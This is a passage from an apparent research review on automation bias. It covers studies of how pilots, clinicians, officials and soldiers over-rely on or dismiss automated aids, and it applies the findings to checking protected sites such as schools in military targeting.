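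A warning system can miss a danger or give a false alarm, and it was unclear whether these errors affect people differently in themselves or only because false alarms are easier to notice. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both kinds equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to give false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount in both cases, but people followed the aid's warnings less when it was prone to false alarms and relied less on its silence when it was prone to misses.

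The effects of false alarms and misses may overlap. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and an imperfect monitoring aid. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more than misses did. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found a marginal trend in the other direction among air traffic controllers, who did slightly worse with an aid prone to misses. Which error is worse probably depends on what else the user can see and how much attention checking takes.

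*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts about possible mid-air conflicts during real operations at American control centres. About 45% were false, yet the researchers found no evidence that controllers in centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or answered them late. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. The alert was a second source for controllers, who were watching the same aircraft on their own screens, whereas a commander usually has no comparable view of a school.

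In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), participants who were busy with another task heard alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when 25% were true they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms. This is a poor strategy if missing a true alarm would be very harmful, because answering every alarm would then be better.

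In a check for protected sites, the same habit would have the perverse effect of making the least sensitive setting protect the most sites. In the invented example of 1,000 targets, 27% of the flags were correct at the original threshold. If staff acted on 27% of flags, chosen at random, they would act on about five of the 18 correct ones. At the lower threshold, 9% of flags were correct, and they would act on about two of 19. At the higher threshold, which is the least sensitive setting, 58% were correct, and they would act on about eight of 14. Real staff would do better because they can read the flag before deciding, but the example shows why testers should measure the system and its users together.

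The findings on false alarms suggest that targeting staff would comply less with flags over time but still rely heavily on an empty result, although this is an inference. Jackson and colleagues made misses as noticeable as false alarms, but in war misses are harder to notice. Staff notice a false flag as soon as they open it and find an empty warehouse. They may learn about a miss only if someone investigates the strike, months later and perhaps in another command.

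Two remedies seem worth testing. One is to tell the staff who use the check when it misses a protected site, including in exercises where known schools are removed from the data. The other is to grade the flags by likelihood. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* that alarms showing how likely a problem was could help people divide their attention between tasks.

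### Explanations and prompts to think

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an aid's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews or answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. In theory, an explanation helps people catch mistakes by letting them look for flaws in the reasoning, but looking takes effort, and the mere presence of an explanation can make the aid appear competent.

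Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people do the thinking. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI with an accuracy of 75% suggested answers. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. For others, the researchers added what they call a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick agreement. There were three of these:

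- The participant had to ask for the suggestion.
- The participant had to answer first and could then revise.
- The participant had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Participants with a forcing function accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who only saw an explanation, though they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The forcing functions also mainly helped people who scored high on "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, and an armed force could not count on all its operators being like that.

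Some explanations reduce overreliance without a forcing step. In five studies, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave 731 people mazes to solve with a simulated AI. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against its benefit. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify, but the explanation helped little when checking took as much work as solving the maze.

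Tests with language models fit this account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of language-model responses. Supporting details made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the models' accuracy, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence in an answer, people judged the answer's accuracy better.

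Participants in these studies answered quiz questions or solved puzzles, and no lives depended on their answers. Military decision-makers have more reason to check, but they also have less time and work within a chain of command. Israeli experiments on approving strikes have found that detail can affect their decisions too.

For protected sites, an explanation should probably be something the reader can check in seconds. A paragraph about why the block resembles a barracks would mostly make the reader more confident. Showing the navy's February 2018 outline and the education ministry's September 2018 outline on one dated photograph would let the commander see the disagreement directly. A language model that combined both records into one summary would hide that disagreement, and seeing disagreement made people in the 2025 experiment more careful.

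A forcing step that appears only with a flag would never reach the commander in the school case, where there is no flag. It would have to come with the nomination itself, for example as a required answer to "What in the latest image shows that this building is in military use?" A compulsory wait is harder to justify, because thirty seconds on each of 1,000 targets adds up to more than eight hours, and staff who dislike the delay will look for a way to turn it off. Using the step only for old records and buildings in towns would take less time and might also keep people from answering by rote.

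### Judging before or after seeing the aid's answer

A person who sees the aid's answer first tends to start from it and adjust too little, an effect called anchoring. The label "barracks" also guides what people look for, so they take a yard for a parade ground. Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the aid's answer should avoid this, and it was one of the three steps Buçinca and colleagues tested. But people can then anchor on their own first answer instead.

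In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays with a working AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and thought it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a provisional answer did not make the task take longer, which weakens the usual objection that it slows people down.

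The order of opinions mattered less in a trial with a language model. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT. In one arm the model gave its opinion first, and in the other the clinician did. In both, the model then described where the two opinions agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%, so clinicians would usually have gained by deferring to it. This makes the trial a weak test of what happens when an aid is confidently wrong.

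Information that operators receive before the software shows them anything can also affect their decisions. In one of the Canadian experiments that Bryant summarised, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether the soldiers they met were hostile. Before some blocks of 12 encounters, they read a briefing that described a general threat. They then reported more hostile soldiers, and the share of friendly or neutral soldiers they misidentified as hostile rose marginally. Their ability to spot real enemies did not improve significantly. A target file titled "naval barracks" may influence a reviewer in the same way.

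These findings suggest, though they do not prove, that someone who did not nominate the target should see the photograph before its label. If the reviewer writes "two-storey building, walled off from the base, small goalposts", that description is evidence from outside the database. The reviewer can then see the result of the automated check. Once an attack is close, a positive flag should probably never wait for this step, because telling the crew about a school matters far more than getting an independent opinion.

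The order also matters for the analyst who nominated the block. The analyst has already committed to calling it a barracks and, if the radiologists are a guide, may discount a correct flag that comes later and see no need to ask anyone else. Disagreements between the flag and the analyst should therefore go automatically to a third person, who receives the photograph and both records but isn't told which record the analyst prefers.

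## Why people over-rely on automated aids, and what aviation and medicine show

A good display can put a dated photograph of the port-town block beside the word "barracks", but the commander still has to look at it, and people often don't once an automated aid has given them an answer. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s, at first mainly with pilots and later mostly with doctors and medical students.

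### Why people check less

Automation bias has two main explanations, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the cognitive-heuristic account and the overtrust account. In the first, people avoid mental effort where they can, so they accept the aid's answer instead of looking for themselves. In the second, people believe the aid is better than it is, and sometimes better than they are. The difference matters in practice because making the photograph easier to open would help a commander who is saving effort, but not one who has seen the playground and believes the software anyway.

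There is evidence for both explanations. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-workers found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed a wrong recommendation when all the contrary information was in plain view. In a later study the link was weak, and Skitka's group argued that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to get. Contrary evidence about a protected site usually takes some work to find, so the effort explanation is probably more relevant here.

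People have limited attention and shift it away from whatever seems to need it least. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found complacency when people had several tasks at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and also found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where it was hard to verify that the aid was right. Many researchers had concluded that the bias occurs only when people are multitasking. Checking the port-town block is a single task that is hard to verify, because a reviewer needs a recent image, the date of the military record and the education ministry's register.

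Lyell and Coiera suspected that mental load was the underlying cause, but their group's later experiment on prescribing does not fit that explanation well. Harder cases and interruptions did not increase the bias. Participants who missed errors experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them, perhaps because they weren't checking.

Time pressure makes people stay closer to an aid's answer. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one of these, people with less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion were more strongly anchored to it, while people with more time to study the case beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effect was weaker in a spatial-reasoning task. If the workload makes checking impossible, Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the resulting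 errors automation bias, because the fault lies with whoever set the pace.

People also trust a system more with each correct answer it gives. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had tested the company's Autopilot in 2016: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". According to Romeo and Conti, users also tend to transfer trust from one AI to the next, although they rarely assume that one colleague is reliable because another was. Operators could therefore trust a new targeting tool because the previous one was reliable.

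A good system produces long runs of correct output. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 targets, only two of the 933 unflagged targets had a protected object in range. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of 200 unflagged targets would work for 33 hours and probably find nothing wrong. The reviewer would reasonably conclude that the system is usually right, but would learn nothing about how it handles recently opened schools unless the 200 targets included some.

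Shared responsibility can also weaken checking, because each person can assume that someone else, or the software, has done it. If a careful check finds a hidden school 80% of the time, one reviewer who checks four-fifths of unflagged targets will find 64% of hidden schools. Three reviewers who all sign the file but each check only a random fifth of those targets will together find 41%, even if they work independently.

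Reminding people that they are responsible may not be enough to make them check an automated aid. In *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI dashboard, participants checked more when the researchers told them that the system could make errors, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect.

### Omission and commission errors in flight

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on over-reliance on automated aids in 1992, using a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of pilots did so even though the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

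Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured the two kinds of error separately. Students did a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had only the gauges, and others also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

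When the computer did not announce an event, students who had it failed to respond correctly 41% of the time (an omission error), compared with 3% for students without it. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time (a commission error).

These effects are large, but the task favoured the unaided group, who noticed almost everything. An aid can do more good where people miss a lot on their own. The gauges were also always correct, whereas a photograph of a building is open to interpretation. The participants were students, but professional pilots have made similar errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors.

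### A silent aid compared with no aid

The closest medical parallel to a school missing from what operators are shown is a prescribing system that gives no alert about a dangerous drug. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 Australian medical students prescribe for invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that would harm that patient. The system either warned about that drug, missed it and wrongly warned about a safe one, or had its alerts switched off. Students could easily open a drug reference in the same system. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

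The students wrongly dropped the safe drug in 64% of the cases where the software warned about it. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) then checked whether students in the uninterrupted cases had opened the reference page for the harmful drug.

| | No aid | Correct warning | No warning about the harmful drug |
|---|---|---|---|
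| Opened the reference page | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| Missed the error | 47% | 8% | 77% |
| Missed it after opening the page | 35% | 8% | 46% |
| Missed it without opening the page | 57% | 9% | 83% |

With the silent aid, students checked about a third as often as they did without one. They were also worse at noticing the error whether or not they checked. If they had checked as often as they did without an aid (47%) but still missed errors at the rates in the last column, they would have missed about 65% of them. Less checking therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 30-point rise in missed errors, and poorer noticing for about 18. This split is rough because careful students are more likely to check and only 37 of the 240 cases in the last column involved a check, but it suggests that making people open the photograph would solve only part of the problem.

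The false warning may have made the problem worse by showing students that the software was running. A targeting screen could have the same effect if it flagged a clinic in the next street but nothing on the target block.

Other researchers have also found that people have difficulty questioning an automated aid when it raises no alarm. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people had more difficulty catching an AI's misses than its false alarms. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians reportedly accept automated guidance most readily when a machine advises that a case is normal. The paper also warns that a usually reliable system may fail on unfamiliar input without reporting any less confidence, so a busy clinician has no cue to look further.

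### A model of the combined errors

A simple model shows when an aid prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose that:

- N proposed targets have a protected object in range.
- The system flags a share s of them, its sensitivity.
- A person checks a share v of the unflagged targets.
- A check finds the protected object with probability d.

The system leaves N(1 − s) conflicts unflagged, and the person finds a share vd of those. The number missed is therefore

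N(1 − s)(1 − vd)

A person without a system who checks every target misses N(1 − d). The following table uses N = 20 and d = 0.8.

| | System flags 90% (s = 0.9) | Objects absent from the data (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No system, every target checked | 4 missed | 4 missed |
| System, no unflagged targets checked | 2 missed | 20 missed |
| System, half of unflagged targets checked | 1.2 missed | 12 missed |
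| System, all unflagged targets checked | 0.4 missed | 4 missed |

In the middle column, even a person who never checks does better than the unaided person, because the system's sensitivity is 0.9 and the person's is 0.8. For new schools that are missing from the data, a person who never checks does far worse than the unaided person, and an aided person can at best match the unaided person by checking everything.

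Real sets of targets contain both established and new sites. In the earlier example, the system flags all 16 established sites but only two of the four new ones. An unaided person who checks everything misses 3.2 established sites and 0.8 new ones on average. An aided person who never checks misses no established sites and two new ones. Total misses fall from four to two, so an army that counted only the total would see an improvement, even though misses of new sites more than double. To do as well on new sites as the unaided person, the aided person would have to check three-quarters of the unflagged ones.

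In the model, a more accurate system can also let more errors through. Suppose the system flags 90% of the 20 conflicts and the staff check half of the unflagged targets, so they miss 1.2. A new version flags 93%, but the staff trust it more and stop checking, so they miss 1.4. They would have missed fewer than before if they had kept checking at the same rate. Lyell and Coiera's review is one source of this concern. As Romeo and Conti summarise it, higher accuracy strengthens trust, and people often fail to examine the output of a system they consider highly reliable. But a version that flagged 99% would cut the misses to 0.2 even if nobody checked, so less accurate systems aren't necessarily safer.

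In the prescribing experiment, students missed 8% of errors when the software flagged them, 77% when it was on but did not flag them, and 47% when it was off. At those rates, software that flagged more than about 44% of errors would reduce the total missed, even though it made students check less. But students would miss many more errors of the kinds it never flags than they would without the software.

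The model assumes that people act on every flag, but users often ignore flags when many are false. If they dismissed one in ten correct flags in the example with s = 0.9, they would miss another 1.8 conflicts. A person who never checked unflagged targets would then miss 3.8 in all, almost as many as the four an unaided person misses. The model also assumes that the system's errors and the person's are independent, but both may fail on the same sites, such as a school that looks like a barracks. If a person finds only 30% of the conflicts the system misses, checking every target leaves 1.4 conflicts undetected instead of 0.4.

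The comparison also favours the unaided person by assuming that they check every target. If they have time to check only half, they miss 12 of the 20. This is the best argument for using such systems in a large war, at least for sites that are in the data.

### Mammograms, colonoscopies and language models

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of cancer risk, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were wrong. Romeo and Conti give the share of correct ratings:

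| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The less experienced radiologists made more commission errors, in which they accepted a risk rating that was too high. Omission errors were similar in all three groups. Experience therefore helped somewhat against false alarms but little against false reassurance, which is the more worrying error for a protected site.

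The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these ratings the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. It also can't show whether a real AI that is usually right would do more good than harm.

The strongest evidence on that comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 participants in breast screening to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-scoring ones and two read the rest, so a person still looked at every image. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 participants, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and reduced the reading work by 44%.

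Screening with AI could have found more cancers overall while missing some that standard screening would catch, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 participants with AI and 1.76 without. Because the difference was small, the researchers concluded only that the AI group did no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but it is much better evidence than a small experiment with planted errors. It shows that people using a good aid can do better on a well-defined task while doing less checking.

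Another finding suggests that d in the model may change over time. In one randomised trial, software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a different study, doctors working without the software found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this decline only as a signal, because the study compared two periods without random assignment. If the decline is real, people who have worked with an aid for months may be worse at finding what it misses.

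In trials, doctors have relied on language models both too much and too little. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians using it must often have failed to get the right answer from it or to accept that answer. The later trial by Everett and colleagues, in which the model compared its assessment with the clinician's, did find a benefit.

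Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the opposite risk. They randomly assigned physicians to receive language model advice that was either error-free or included errors, and let them decide whether to use it. The faulty advice misled physicians even though all had training in AI. Like the mammogram experiment, the study compared faulty advice with good advice, rather than with no advice.

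Most of these trials used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's reasoning. A classifier trained to identify from a doctor's notes whether the doctor had help from the chatbot did little better than chance. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it would not reveal a few cases in which a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion.

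### Null results from public administration

Officials who decide on benefits, contracts or inspections work more like targeting staff than radiologists do. They handle files, follow rules and often never meet the people affected. Some of the best-known experiments in this field found no automation bias.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants judged cases using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

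This result is compatible with the medical ones because the studies made different comparisons. Lyell and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person. People may defer too much to both kinds of adviser. If a commander would accept the wrong label "barracks" for a school as readily from an analyst as from a screen, replacing the software with an analyst would not protect the school.

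Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs. In an experiment about teachers' contracts, participants were more inclined to dismiss a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than one with a Dutch-sounding name. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They were tested soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

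Romeo and Conti list two more studies, by Selten and colleagues (2023) and by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), that found no automation bias and instead emphasised confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. Staff with this bias who are looking for barracks would accept a blank result at once but dispute a flag marking the site as a school.

These experiments don't show that public bodies are safe from over-reliance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because of a faulty accounting system. Managers accepted the system's figures over substantial contrary evidence, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. That failure involved many people, so an experiment in which one person reads a short case could not reproduce it.

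### What should carry over to military decisions

People look less for problems when software is supposed to look for them, so they miss more of the problems that the software misses. This finding is the most likely to carry over to targeting, because it appears in both flight tasks and prescribing and doesn't depend on the subject matter. The problem may even be worse in targeting, since getting a new satellite image takes far longer than opening a drug reference.

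High stakes probably won't prevent over-reliance. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with an alert system that was right 70% of the time. Participants in a high-risk scenario trusted it more than others did, particularly under a heavy workload. The risk was only simulated, but the result is some evidence that people don't automatically take more care when lives are involved.

Expertise should help if it is relevant to the task. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with a wrong AI recommendation. The military equivalent would be an imagery analyst who knows what schools in the region look like, rather than simply a high-ranking officer. But experience did not reduce omission errors among the radiologists or the pilots, so even an analyst with this knowledge may not ask about a school that the screen doesn't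 show.

The effects are unlikely to be the same size in real use. Researchers plant many errors in a short session because studying rare errors would require thousands of participants. The prescribing software was wrong in half of the cases in which it was switched on. People would have much less reason to check real software that fails once in several hundred cases, so they might catch an even smaller share of its errors. But students prescribing for invented patients may be less careful than staff planning a real attack.

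The success of AI in breast screening may not carry over to protected sites either. In screening, the software and the radiologist look at the same recent image, which usually shows the cancer if there is one. Health services also learn about many of their misses within a few years, when the cancers appear. A targeting check often relies on old records, and an army may never find out what it hit. A similar benefit is plausible in the closest military equivalent, a search for well-recorded hospitals in a town with current images.

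Most of these experiments also tested people working alone. In targeting, an analyst, an operator, a legal adviser and a commander handle the same file in turn. They could catch more errors than one person would, or each could assume the others had caught them. Experiments on individual pilots and doctors can't show which is more likely.

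## Experiments on people deciding whether to use force

Some researchers have studied simulated military decisions instead of aviation or medical ones. Participants launched missiles, identified aircraft, shot at people in video clips or approved strikes. The results conflict. In one pair of experiments, people usually deferred to random advice that contradicted their own judgment. In another study, military personnel trusted a targeting system less than they trusted a human analyst. The studies differ in who took part, what participants could see for themselves and what counted as a mistake.

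### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated armed drone. The first had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 American adults who took part online.

On each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph carried a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or as civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had told them that sparing an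 enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

The robot told participants that it could process the images but might be wrong. In fact it could not process them, and it disagreed with half the answers whether or not they were correct.

| | University | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
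| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

There were only two possible answers and most first answers were right, so random disagreement from the robot led people to change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy applies only to the trials where the robot disagreed, which were half of the total. When the robot agreed, people kept their answers about 98% of the time, so accuracy over all trials probably fell by about half as much, to roughly 63% and 53%.

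People deferred to the robot mainly when they were unsure. Those who changed their identification had an average initial confidence of about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept it. People also deferred more often if they thought the robot was intelligent. Its appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of one, and online, a version that answered in a text box changed people's minds almost as often (65%) as the two that talked (68% and 69%).

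Participants could not check the advice. The photograph stayed on the screen, but nothing in it showed which symbol it had carried, and participants never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. Deferring is fairly sensible for someone who only half remembers the symbol and believes their partner was watching too. The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people would have deferred to another person as often. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise.

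Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that in real decisions, unreliable advice to do harm may sway people less than unreliable advice to refrain. This would help protect a building only if somebody had already judged it to be civilian, and the commander in the port town starts from the word "barracks".

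### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a different task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They wanted a broader sample because earlier research was often limited to aviation or to narrow samples. They cite Mary Cummings's 2004 paper on time-critical decision support as part of that research.

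Participants identified aircraft as belonging to their own side or the enemy by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten trials with the aircraft partly hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. On most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

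People changed their answers on 23% of the trials with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the modelled chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

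Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, since the advice was sometimes right. The curve measures how willing people were to change their answers, which is only loosely related to over-reliance. The share of changes that were improvements is a better measure of decision quality. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

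The task was also very hard for untrained people. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who scored zero, a difference in the expected direction.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed errors only in the easier trials, in which enough of the aircraft was visible to work out the answer.

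| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with advice from an AI | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer to follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice. These include trials where the advice was right, so 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled people. The last row uses only the trials with wrong advice. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice on 20 of about 258 such trials, or 8%, and the public on 143 of about 796, or 18%. These match the modelled figures, which also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI.

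The last row is the relevant one for a commander with a wrong label on the screen. The smaller percentages give the overall rate of such errors, which depends on how accurate the system is. An aid that was wrong on one trial in 100 would produce far fewer errors in total, even if people followed every wrong answer.

Both rates would be higher if they included only people whose first answer was right, because the AI can't mislead someone who has already made the same mistake.

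The third row is harder to interpret because it almost certainly includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If it didn't, cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89%. Kahn and colleagues, however, call it algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets and the public were equally prone to it.

Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often each group accepted useful advice. The cadets averaged 77% in practice, so perhaps 59 of their 258 first answers were wrong, and they corrected 29, or about half. The public averaged 52%, so about 382 of their 796 first answers were wrong, and they corrected 78, or about a fifth. The cadets may therefore have been better at using good advice as well as at resisting bad advice, but this is only an estimate, because practice had no time limit and nothing hid the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues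 acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers on 8.5% of trials when told the adviser was well tested and on 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst.

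It is unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from their training. They were better at the task from the start, although the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. They were also surveyed in 2025, after language models had become widely used, while the public was surveyed in 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no technical knowledge and that most people's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is right, but attitudes may have changed, and a student in 2025 had probably seen AI give confident but wrong answers. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

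The cadets were 236 volunteers from the 529 the course director had emailed, and none was yet an officer. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers and officers in mid-career or later. They also cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a scenario at once to see which ones affect people's answers, in the US military. They report that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about its proper use and oversight. These attitudes may not predict how the same people would act if they had ten seconds to decide and the label they were shown was wrong.

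### Shooting with labels on the screen

The Australian experiment with imitation Athena labels let participants see the target for themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken et al. asked 81 officer cadets to play a gunner protecting colleagues 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached the colleagues and took out an object. The cadets were to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. The labels in the clips were correct, incorrect or absent.

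The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the clips had been too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. The labels still made no significant difference.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, see this as a challenge to both optimists and pessimists, since both assume that soldiers will pay attention to what the software shows. They suggest that people may prefer to rely on what they see for themselves. They also note that they had told the cadets the labels could be wrong. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake.

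Half the labels were incorrect, so participants showed good judgement in ignoring them. The experiment shows that people can disregard a bad aid when they can see its errors. It doesn't show how they would treat an aid that was right 99 times out of 100, which is closer to the problem with a good targeting system.

The second round was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 27 cadets made 162 decisions in each of the two series of clips, or about 54 for each type of label, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected. When the labels on blurred clips were wrong, cadets said in 45% of responses that the labels had made the decision worse.

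The cadets' errors are more worrying than the result on labels. In one series the stranger held either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. When the stranger wore military clothing and had an incorrect label, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94% with the rifle and 32% with the camera in clear footage, and 87% and 20% in blurred footage. Most cadets would therefore have shot the person with the camera. These figures are evidence against the paper's description of the cadets as hesitant to shoot.

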